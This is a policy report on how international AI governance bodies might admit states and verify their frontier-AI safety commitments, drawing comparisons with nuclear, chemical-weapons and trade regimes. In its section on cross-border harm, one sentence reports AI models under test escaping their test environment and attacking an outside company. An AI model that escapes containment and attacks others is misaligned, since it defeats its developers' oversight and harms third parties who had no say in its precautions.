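# Criteria for admitting states to international AI governance bodies and verifying their safety commitments

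## What an international AI body would do and why its entry rules matter

An international AI governance body is an organisation through which states together study artificial intelligence, set rules for it or supervise the companies that build it. Every such body needs admission criteria, the conditions a state must meet to become a member. There are two kinds of criteria. A values test concerns a state's political system or principles, such as democracy or human rights. A safety test concerns only what the state does to control the risks of the most advanced AI in its territory.

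The choice between them became practical in 2026. In June, as Gizmodo reported, the American developer OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate action on AI, including a slowdown of development. In September, leaders from several continents urged UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Neither proposal settled which states would belong.

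### Frontier AI and compute

General-purpose AI is software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of tasks, such as writing text or computer code, producing images or operating a computer. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI. It consists of the models that *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes as at or near the state of the art, and the agents that developers build on them, which pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision. Because the frontier keeps moving, an admission criterion that names particular models would soon be outdated. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) observed that the frontier models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available.

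Developers train a model by running enormous numbers of calculations to adjust the strengths of its internal connections, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Engineers often measure compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch, including data, specialised labour and compute, at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

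Few countries can afford to develop advanced AI. In 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China held 15%, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). These shares would not include secret facilities. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private firms built 91% of the notable models, so a state joining an AI body mostly makes promises about how companies will behave.

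A frontier state has at least one frontier developer. A host state has large AI data centres but no frontier developer of its own. Most countries are neither, and use what foreign firms sell or release. The same safety test would therefore require different work from different states. A frontier state would have to supervise the training and release of models, while a host state would mainly need to know who is renting its machines and for what.

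### How one state's lax oversight reaches others

Weak supervision in one country can hurt people in another. Customers can reach a model over the internet from almost anywhere. Some developers also publish their models' weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall such an open-weight model after release and that its safeguards are easier to remove. Accidents can also cross borders. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, as Booth (2026) recounts in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's precautions, and distance would not have protected it.

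Companies can also shift work to jurisdictions with lax standards. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses this practice, usually called regulatory arbitrage. Stricter states then lose business, and their legislators hear complaints about it. Ho and colleagues concluded that national regulation may fail to manage AI's risks even inside the state that regulates, because AI products and accidents cross its borders.

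The world does not necessarily need a new organisation. *International AI Institutions*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of 49 proposals for such bodies, also lists alternatives. States can regulate at home in ways that affect other countries, control chip exports, apply existing international law to AI, or adapt existing agencies. But the first two options depend on having a large market or control over the chip supply chain. A country with neither has much less bargaining power, and the United Nations panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise even to assess frontier models. For these countries, an international body is probably the only way to gain any assurance about systems they did not build.

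### Five jobs and the members they need

Ho and colleagues identified eight functions that international institutions could perform, from supporting safety research to controlling inputs such as chips, and grouped them into four model institutions. Other authors group the functions differently, but most of what they describe falls into five jobs: scientific assessment, standards, monitoring, joint development and benefit sharing. Which states a body should admit depends heavily on which of these jobs it does.

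A body that assesses the science of AI benefits from having members from many countries. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research for governments without telling them what to do. For AI, Ho and colleagues proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, with broad geographic representation in its decision-making bodies and working groups made up mostly of scientists. They warned that the more governments a commission tries to represent, the harder it may be to reach agreement on a young and disputed science. The UN has since set up a similar panel, whose role UN News (2026) describes as "scientific rather than regulatory". Its 40 members, who all serve in a personal capacity, include people from the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel. There is little reason to make such a body hard to join. It issues no licences and holds no dangerous technology,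 so an expert from a badly regulated country does no damage by taking part and may know things that the others do not.

The balance is less clear for standards. A standard that few states adopt leaves the arbitrage problem unchanged, which argues for wide membership, but wide membership is slow. Ho and colleagues suggested that smaller groups of frontier states, or of aligned states with relevant expertise, might have to deal with urgent risks first, and warned that such a club may find it harder to enlist other countries later. Standards can also spread without membership. Many states outside the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, follow its standards because they judge it to be in their own interest.

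A body that monitors AI development needs the frontier states as members, especially if it restricts what developers may train. On the 2025 figures, a body without the United States and China would cover a tenth of the compute in the largest known clusters and 13 of 107 notable models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would halt progress toward AI far beyond human ability, reflects this by making the two countries the initial members of its Executive Council. Others may join if they have significant power or specific leverage over AI development. The founders of such a body care less about whether a candidate deserves a seat than about whether the agreement could work without it. A values test that excluded either the United States or China would defeat the agreement's purpose, and because both countries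 know this, each can refuse conditions that a smaller state would have to accept.

A body that develops AI jointly has more reason to restrict its membership. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) have proposed that mid-sized economies pool compute, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models. Partners in such a project would share model weights and training methods, the most sensitive assets in the field, and one careless or hostile partner could leak them to everyone. Ho and colleagues accepted that a body which develops and distributes frontier AI might need to exclude states likely to use it for non-peaceful purposes, or require members to join a governance regime first. They also thought a joint safety research project might have to restrict membership to protect the models it studied. Questions about a government's intentions seem out of place when admitting states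 to a science panel, but they are hard to avoid in joint development.

A programme to share the benefits of AI is meant to serve the countries with the least, but a demanding safety test could keep them out. The United Nations panel cites an estimate that 118 countries, most in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a comparison of national preparations, found higher overall readiness in high-income countries, so a criterion that rewards well-staffed agencies will partly measure wealth. Sharing AI also risks spreading technology with military or criminal uses. A programme could address both concerns by offering supervised access to a model while withholding the weights, and set its entry conditions accordingly.

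One organisation could do several of these jobs, but it would then have to choose between conflicting entry rules or create different classes of membership. The Carnegie Endowment paper predicts several overlapping institutions, some universal and some narrow. That arrangement matches members to tasks better. It also lets a state that dislikes one body's conditions join another or found its own.

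### Signing, joining, certification and verification

News reports and diplomatic texts often fail to distinguish between signing a declaration, joining a body, certification and verification. Suppose a host state promises that nobody will train a model above an agreed amount of compute on its territory. Signing a declaration records the promise. Joining a body gives the state duties towards the other members and gives them a forum in which to complain. Certification would establish that the state has a law against such training and a regulator able to apply it. Verification would be needed to show that no such training took place in its data centres.

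Signing a call or declaration requires the least of a government, and usually nobody decides whether it may sign. The September call stayed open to endorsement by any leader. By 22 September, leaders from 21 countries and the European Commission had endorsed it, but the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Companies can sign too, and ten joined six governments in signing the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

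Joining an international AI body creates a legal, or at least institutional, relationship. A state needs approval to join unless it is a founder, like the 29 countries that signed the agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization in July, as reported in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Membership alone proves little about a state's conduct. A body may examine candidates before or after admitting them, and the order affects when governments come under pressure.

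In jurisdictional certification, the international body itself examines how a state regulates AI developers and decides whether that regulation meets an agreed standard. The model is civil aviation. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, the International Civil Aviation Organization audits the laws and other measures by which states carry out its standards, not the industry. Ho and colleagues suggested that states could restrict imports of AI from countries without a certificate, much as they close their airspace to flights from uncertified jurisdictions. The Carnegie paper describes a narrower aviation penalty, in which member states should bar an airline that violates the rules. A member can fail its audit and still keep its seat, and a body could also certify a state that is not a member.

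Verification procedures give one party evidence, beyond the other's word, that the other is keeping a rule. Ho and colleagues ordered the options by how intrusive they are. In the least intrusive, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. In a more intrusive option, an organisation reviews each state's regulations and sometimes their enforcement. In the most intrusive, inspectors look for large data centres and enter them, which partly resembles how the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Self-reporting yields only a self-declaration, a state's unchecked statement of what it does, and even a thorough review of laws can miss a secret training run. But it is harder to get states to agree to methods that would reveal more.

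### Political alignment and agreement on a rule

Political alignment is agreement between states on political system, values or foreign policy. Aligned states may still regulate AI differently, and rivals may be able to regulate it alike. When the Carnegie Endowment published its paper in 2024, the European Union was adopting a binding AI Act while the United States relied mainly on voluntary commitments from companies. Within the Union, France, Germany and Italy had misgivings about strict rules for the largest models. Shared vocabulary is also a poor guide to how states regulate. Declarations from the G7 group of rich democracies and from China's foreign ministry use many of the same adjectives, including "safe" and "trustworthy", but the countries' national rules differ widely.

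China shows why a safety test needs precise wording. It imposes strict, binding rules on generative AI, so it would score well on a questionnaire that asked only whether a state has enforceable AI law. Yet according to the Carnegie Endowment paper, the main purpose of those rules is to control information, including content about the "subversion of state power". Enforceable AI law doesn't necessarily require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, and a democracy can fail to require such testing as easily as an autocracy.

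It is unclear whether rivals can agree on a narrow rule. Ho and colleagues expected adequate monitoring across the major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, but thought the safety of advanced systems could be a shared interest of the major powers. The evidence from 2026 is thin. Germany, Kazakhstan, Norway and the United Arab Emirates all endorsed the September call, which shows that very different governments can support the same text on frontier AI. But the text is not binding and does not provide for inspections.

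Whether a body could admit states on safety grounds alone depends on three questions. Which conditions are minimal, meaning that the body could not do its job if members ignored them? Can an outsider check a state's self-declaration against those conditions by desk screening, using published laws, reports and records without a visit? And where documents are not enough, can states that distrust each other verify the claim without revealing secrets they would never agree to share?

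## How existing AI bodies decide which states may join

Some existing AI bodies require member states to hold certain values, some require a certain level of capability, some admit only states from one region, and some admit any sovereign state. None of the main bodies has a safety test. When governments make safety commitments, nobody checks beforehand that they can keep them.

### Values tests at the Global Partnership and the Council of Europe

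The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) brings governments and outside experts together to promote responsible AI. It began in 2020 with fifteen founding members and now has 46 member countries plus the European Union, according to *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. Its work rests on AI principles adopted in 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, point out that GPAI's founders described it in terms of human rights and its members' democratic values. On their reading, a state joins because it already holds a political commitment, which is separate from how it supervises AI companies.

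The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. In the preamble, the signatories recognise the value of extending their cooperation to other states with the same values (Council of Europe, *Rámcový dohovor Rady Európy o umelej inteligencii a ľudských právach*, in Slovak). Under the admission procedure in Article 31, the Council's Committee of Ministers may invite further states to accede if all the existing parties consent. A single party can therefore keep a candidate out, even if the candidate shares the signatories' values.

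### A comparison of fifteen instruments

Guey and colleagues, four of the five based at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared GPAI and the Council of Europe convention with thirteen other international AI instruments. They chose prominent examples from Western and like-minded bodies, the UN system, regional strategies of the global South, and initiatives led by China. The fifteen include organisations that a state can join, but also declarations, ethics codes and a law, the EU AI Act.

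Working from public documents, they recorded each instrument's entry rule and gave it a breadth score, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for universal membership. A formalisation score, from 0 to 5, counted how many parts of a working institution were in place: a charter, permanent staff, funding, rules for taking decisions and a settled membership. To measure what each instrument is for, they scored its emphasis on various principles as 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the scores:

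*orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)*

The result can range from −2 to +3. A negative result means rights and safety outweigh sovereignty, development and openness, and a positive result means the reverse. The EU AI Act scores −2.0, which requires the maximum for both rights and safety and zero for the other three principles.

| Instrument | Entry rule | Orientation | Breadth | Formalisation |
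|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI | Values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Values | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | Values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| OECD AI Principles | Capability | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Region | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |
| ASEAN guide | Region | 0.0 | 0.33 | 2 |
| African Union strategy | Region | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
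| Bletchley summit declaration | Club | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Seoul summit declaration | Club | −0.5 | 0.55 | 2 |
| BRICS statement | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Open to all | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UNESCO ethics recommendation | Open to all | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| China's 2023 governance initiative | Open to all | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, as proposed | Open to all | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |

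All four instruments with a values test fall on the rights-and-safety side, averaging −1.25, while the four open to all average about +1.1. Guey and colleagues see two ideas of what an AI institution is for. Some founders gather like-minded states and accept a small membership in return for cohesion, while others gather as many states as possible around access to AI and accept that they will agree on less. China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) would be the first standing body to combine open entry, no values test and an agenda centred on development.

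Western leadership explains the scores at least as well as the entry rule does, so values tests may not be the cause of the pattern. All eight Western and like-minded instruments score below zero, but only four of them have a values test. The EU AI Act, which has a regional rule, has the most extreme score, and the OECD principles, which have a capability rule, have the same score as GPAI.

The formula also adds rights and safety together, so an instrument with full marks for safety and nothing on the other four principles would score −1.0, the same as one with full marks for rights alone. The scores therefore can't show whether a body could set strict safety conditions for admission without also demanding shared values.

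Several of the codings are open to dispute. Guey and colleagues classify GPAI's entry rule as values and the OECD's as capability, although GPAI's work rests on the OECD's principles. They also say that only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combine universal membership with a development agenda. UNESCO's recommendation is just as open, and its orientation score is only half a point below that of the 2023 initiative, so whether it belongs in the same group depends on the cutoff for a development agenda.

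Guey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally test whether other coders would reach the same scores, and they released their data so that others can check. They also had to infer WAICO's purpose from a founding statement, and early statements tend to be broader than the negotiated legal texts they had for several of the comparators. Their draft dates from June 2026, a month before any state signed the WAICO agreement, so its predictions can now be compared with what happened.

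### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang announced the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Under the agreement, WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered there, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It is to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

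China's state broadcaster reported in 央视新闻's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) that eight more states signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at the end of July: Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman who, on 9 November, put the number of founding members at 38 and invited more states to join. The label "founding member" evidently includes states that did not sign at the ceremony.

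Signing the agreement is only part of joining. China's legislature approved it on 6 November (北京日报, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026), making China the first country to do so. Russia's government then issued an order accepting the agreement, according to an 18 November report (Казаков, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026). The order instructs the Russian foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, which suggests that China keeps the record of who has joined as well as hosting the organisation. Many of the 38 founders may so far have only signed, and in November the Chinese spokesman was still describing preparations to set the organisation up.

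The agreement covers purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership, according to 央视新闻's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), another report from the state broadcaster. The report does not specify a voting majority, a procedure for later applicants or terms of withdrawal, and how open WAICO will be depends on such details. If members vote on each applicant, they could reject a state they disliked without any written values test. If members can leave at short notice, states can join with little risk, but they can also easily escape any duty that the organisation later adopts.

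The state broadcaster's report gives more detail on obligations. Members stay free to cooperate with third parties, and joining will not place "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development. That wording does not rule out constraints that members think necessary, but the report lists none. The planned work is mainly training, technical cooperation, joint research and matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary from a communications body in the former Soviet region, also lists harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source AI.

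WAICO therefore appears to have no safety test for membership, and it hardly needs one for most of its planned work, since a state can benefit from training without regulating frontier developers well. The lack of a test would matter more if WAICO began to set safety standards, because its members would have joined on the understanding that it would leave their AI development largely alone.

### Three predictions and the actual founders

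Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries largely absent from Western-led bodies, and that few would belong to GPAI. They also predicted that WAICO's founding arrangements would contain no values-based or political condition.

The prediction about developing countries has held up well. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists ten African and twelve Asian countries among the original 29 signatories, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. China is presumably the 29th. Of the eight states that signed at the end of July, only Brunei is rich. These reports name no G7 country among the founders.

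WAICO probably has no values test, but this is harder to confirm. Its founders include an electoral democracy (Brazil), a one-party state (Cuba) and a theocracy (Iran), so they cannot all have passed a demanding political test. But founders rarely face the conditions they set for others. The state broadcaster's account mentions sovereign equality and mutual respect as principles for members, which is consistent with an open admission rule. The treaty's membership provisions would settle how WAICO treats later applicants.

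Overlap with GPAI is small, as predicted. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* names Brazil and Serbia among the founders, and both also belong to GPAI. There may be somewhat more overlap, since the reports do not name every African and Asian signatory. Brazil and Serbia show that a state can pass a values test in one body and still join another that has no such test.

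The founders' list also shows a weakness in the breadth score, which measures which states may join rather than how many do. WAICO scores 1.00 and GPAI 0.50, but WAICO has 38 founders and GPAI has 46 member countries. WAICO's formalisation score is out of date. A treaty with rules on decisions and membership would raise it from 1 to about 3.

Guey and colleagues think WAICO is best suited to be a place where developing countries form a common position to take to larger forums. The list of founders is consistent with that view, but also with the simpler explanation that these governments want Chinese technology and training and the agreement requires little of them in return.

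### The International Network and the United Nations

Among existing AI bodies, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does the work closest to a safety test. It links government institutes and offices that study how to evaluate advanced AI. It started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began without official evaluators from China, the second-largest producer of notable models.

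Guey and colleagues treat the network as having a values test, and its breadth score of 0.25 is the lowest of the fifteen. But its founders also had a practical reason to choose one another, because offices that evaluate models have methods and results to exchange, and most states have no such office. A rule based on this expertise would be a capability test, not a safety test, since an institute can be excellent at measuring a model's dangerous capabilities and have no power to stop a company from releasing it. The network's members could probably supply the experts who examine candidates for an admission system, but membership in the network does not prove that their own governments would pass the examination.

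All UN members may join the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in 2025 through the same resolution that created the scientific panel. States do not join the panel, because its experts serve as individuals. Guey and colleagues give the panel and dialogue together an orientation of 0.0, because the UN's large development agenda balances its commitment to human rights. That commitment does not exclude any state from the dialogue, and states that do not regulate AI may also take part. Because every government already has a seat, the UN cannot offer one as a reward for better oversight.

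WAICO and the UN dialogue are both open to all, and could compete for the attention of developing countries. Guey and colleagues considered whether other universal agencies already do what WAICO proposes, in particular the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which works to close the digital divide. They answered that the ITU is a technical agency within the UN system, not a general rule-making body for AI. That distinction is reasonable, but it does not establish that nobody else offers developing countries help with digital technology on open terms.

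### The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration

Two texts from the autumn of 2026 contain material that could be used to build a safety test. Neither created a body with members or required governments to show anything before signing.

In the September Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, leaders asked AI companies to accept mandatory testing before they launch a model. Stanciuc reported that the leaders also wanted qualified outside experts to have enough access to assess the risks. They called on governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region could use trusted evaluations. They also proposed that a new international body, which UN members might set up, convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

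A leader whose country had no testing law could still endorse all of this, and few of the signatories had a frontier developer to test. The endorsements are therefore a poor guide to which states would qualify under the recommended rules.

Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The governments were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Dutch list has three more governments and one fewer company than the Canadian prime minister's release on the Paris call. France, Japan and the United Kingdom were missing from the September call when the Dutch government published it. Bahrain, a monarchy, has little in common politically with Norway or Canada, so governments evidently did not have to pass a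 values test to sign.

The governments of the United States and China did not sign in Paris. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, as did Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Mistral AI and Synthesia, but no Chinese developer did. Important American developers have therefore made commitments that their own government has not.

The commitments are more specific than those of most declarations. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build in ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They also said the International Network could help make evaluation methods accessible to countries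 in different regions, which could help states outside the network.

Some of the promises are hard to enforce. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that gives outsiders little access now could argue that it need not give more. The signatories also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. Each government can therefore decide how demanding the standard is for companies on its territory, and one with weak rules could keep the promise in full. An international body would need a common minimum standard to use the declaration as a safety test. The declaration does not set one, although the signatories have agreed to develop a shared framework for evaluation and risk management.

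## How nuclear, chemical and trade bodies admit states

Governments designing an AI body can learn from older organisations in other fields, whose entry rules differ widely. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the World Trade Organization (WTO) require a lot from a state before it joins. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires almost nothing beforehand but a great deal soon afterwards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) requires little at either point, because its inspections depend on separate agreements.

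### Membership and inspection at the IAEA

The IAEA promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Any member of the UN or its specialised agencies could become a founder, without being assessed, by signing the IAEA Statute within 90 days of 26 October 1956 and then ratifying it. Every later applicant needs a recommendation from the 35-member Board of Governors and the approval of the General Conference, where each member state has one vote. Both bodies decide on admission by simple majority.

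Under Article IV of the IAEA Statute, the Board and the Conference must determine that the applicant is "able and willing to carry out the obligations of membership". As a mild test of values, they must also consider whether it can and will respect the aims and principles of the UN Charter. The Statute doesn't specify what evidence would satisfy either requirement.

According to the IAEA's guide for applicants, a government applies by writing to the Director General, using the agency's model letter. The secretariat passes the request to the Board, and the Conference votes at its annual meeting, normally in September. Membership begins on the day the state deposits its acceptance with the United States government. None of the published steps involves a visit or a review of the applicant's nuclear laws. Most countries have joined, and Wikipedia's *Member states of the International Atomic Energy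 Agency* lists 181 members as of December 2025.

A state can join the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) without opening its nuclear sites to inspectors. The IAEA applies safeguards (inspections and accounting for nuclear material) to projects it supports, to arrangements between states when the parties request it, and to a state's own activities when that state requests it. Most states accept much wider inspection under a separate agreement, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which requires members without nuclear weapons to place all their nuclear material under "full-scope" safeguards.

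A state can belong to the IAEA without having to open most of its power reactors to inspection. India helped prepare the agency's launch in the 1950s but never joined the NPT. In 2008 it had 23 power reactors in operation or under construction, and its treaty obligations placed only six of them under safeguards, according to *Membership Expansion in the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, an analysis from the Indian defence research institute IDSA.

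Keeping the two apart lets rivals belong to one organisation while accepting different degrees of inspection, and an AI body could do the same.

Two other parts of the Statute would help an AI body that cannot work without certain states. The Statute could take effect only after 18 states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. An AI treaty could similarly require both the United States and China to ratify it before it takes effect. The Statute also reserves Board seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, so technical strength gives a state more influence but is not required for entry.

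### The Nuclear Suppliers Group's five factors

The Nuclear Suppliers Group consists of 48 governments that coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. It has no treaty or formal secretariat, and its guidelines are not legally binding, although participants commit to applying them through national law. The group traces its origins to 1974, when India, which was not a recognised nuclear power, exploded a nuclear device.

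The group adopted its present list of admission factors in 2001. As IDSA reproduces the text, existing participants should consider, among other things, whether an applicant:

- can supply the goods that the guidelines cover, including goods in transit;
- adheres to the guidelines and acts in accordance with them;
- has a legally based system of export controls in force;
- belongs to the NPT, one of four regional treaties or an equivalent agreement, complies with it fully and, "as appropriate", has full-scope safeguards;
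- supports international efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

The export-control factor is the closest any of these four organisations comes to a safety test, and a state can satisfy it whatever its form of government. Participants can judge it from documents, since the chair normally circulates information on the applicant's export-control laws and procedures.

But every existing participant must agree to admit the applicant, and the rules do not require a government to base a refusal on the listed factors. A newcomer also gains a veto over later decisions. According to VCDNP's brief *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), participants agree on changes to the guidelines by consensus and then adopt them in national law. Existing participants therefore have reason to ask whether a candidate would obstruct the group, as well as whether it controls its exports. Obstruction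 would be a bigger worry for an AI body run by consensus, because its technical thresholds would need frequent revision.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has applied its rules flexibly. Argentina joined in April 1994, the year before it acceded to the NPT, because a separate agreement had just brought full-scope safeguards into force there. The rules require applicants to commit to the group's guidelines before joining, but China, which joined in 2004, wrote that it would follow them "once admitted". IDSA, which is arguing India's case, complains that the group overlooked this, and the wording it quotes does depart from the rule.

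### India's application

In 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its requirement that buyers without recognised nuclear-weapon status have full-scope safeguards. India pledged to separate its civilian and military facilities and decided to put eight more reactors under safeguards. The exemption committed participants to tell the group about transfers to India they approved, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. China had opposed the exemption but did not want to be the only holdout, according to the Atlantic Council's *India and the NSG*.

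India applied for full participation in the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, and Pakistan followed within days. *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid* (Kimball, 2016) reports that US Secretary of State John Kerry wrote to doubtful governments that India was a "like-minded" state deserving admission. China's ambassador in Vienna objected that a state had to belong to the NPT before the group could consider its application. The group met in Seoul in June and failed to agree.

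The two sides disagreed about whether the 2001 factors were conditions or considerations. A senior official at the Chinese Foreign Ministry called NPT membership "a mandatory standard". According to an American paper quoted in IDSA's *India and NSG*, participants only had to consider the factors, and a candidate did not have to meet them all. The American reading fits the text better, since the text calls them "factors to be considered". But China could point out that all the group's existing participants had signed the NPT, as World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016) noted. Because the group decided by consensus, China could block admission even if the other participants rejected its reading.

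Accounts differ on how isolated China was. The Observer Research Foundation (2016), an Indian think tank, reported that about 40 countries wanted to admit India at once, while Brazil, Mexico and Switzerland wanted the group to announce membership criteria at the same time. Diplomats who spoke anonymously to Kimball's publication described widespread concern about a "politically based" approach. Some governments that publicly supported India joined China in asking for more consultation. Both accounts could be accurate, because when one state is certain to object, others can publicly support a candidate without facing the consequences of admitting it.

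Political motives influenced the support for India's admission as well as the veto against it. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) recorded the argument that India was too big and important to ignore. Opponents replied that some governments' reasons for including it had little or nothing to do with non-proliferation. A clear rule applied equally to India and Pakistan might have answered some of these objections, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group did look for one. *Nuclear Suppliers Discuss Membership* (Arms Control Association, 2016) reported that the group continued a "two-step" process on states outside the NPT in November 2016. *Export Group Mulls Membership Terms* (Davenport, 2017) reported that it was considering draft criteria.

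India was still outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group ten years after applying. India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* describes one of the many diplomatic statements of support India has received. India already has much of what participation would have helped it obtain. It made nuclear cooperation agreements with several suppliers after the 2008 exemption, and Dutta (2026) reports in *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years* that Australia agreed to sell it uranium in July 2026. The group therefore has less to offer India in return for new commitments. An AI body would have the same difficulty if its members sold advanced chips to a state that had failed its admission test.

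### Open accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires their destruction. Under *Article XX*, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, any state that did not sign before the convention took effect may accede "at any time thereafter". Existing parties do not vote, and a candidate does not have to show that it has suitable laws or has given up its weapons. A government with a secret stockpile may join, and the other parties have good reason to want it to, because it must then declare and destroy what it has.

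Even a politically disputed applicant needs nobody's approval to join the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), and the only room for argument is over whether it is a state. *Palestine's withdrawal of its instrument of accession to the CWC* (2018) describes how Palestine deposited its accession on 29 December 2017 and was due to become the 193rd party thirty days later. It withdrew the document in early January 2018, then acceded again later that year.

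Within 30 days of the convention taking effect for a new party, that party must declare any chemical weapons, any factories for producing them and its plans for destruction, according to *Information About the Convention*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. It must also declare other facilities designed for developing such weapons, including laboratories. Parties also report on their chemical industries and accept routine inspections and short-notice "challenge" inspections, which another party can request if it suspects a violation. The convention protects commercial and military secrets during inspections.

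Nearly every country has accepted these terms. The treaty record for the Chemical Weapons Convention lists 193 parties. This is strong evidence that demanding duties need not keep membership small, at least when they apply to everyone and no rival can block an applicant.

Open accession lets a state join before the other parties know anything about its conduct, so they have to check it afterwards. The first evidence they receive is the state's own declaration. A dishonest government can therefore benefit from a member's reputation until inspectors find what it left out.

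### Negotiated entry at the World Trade Organization

The WTO is open to any state or customs territory that controls its own trade policy, "on terms to be agreed". The rules allow two-thirds of the members to approve those terms, but in practice all members must agree, according to the WTO's *Accessions*. A working party of members negotiates with the applicant, which has to bring its trade policies into line with WTO rules and guarantee minimum access to its markets. The WTO reported in 2023 that 25 countries were negotiating to join. Its accession database covers 38 members that have joined in this way, each with its own commitments.

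Qin (2003) points out in *"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the WTO Legal System* that the WTO's founding agreement places no limit on what members may ask of an applicant. Members can therefore demand things that they do not do themselves. They made little use of this power before China joined in December 2001. The main text of a typical accession agreement was no more than two pages of standard provisions. China's agreement, negotiated over 15 years, had 11 pages, nine annexes and 143 binding paragraphs from the working party's report.

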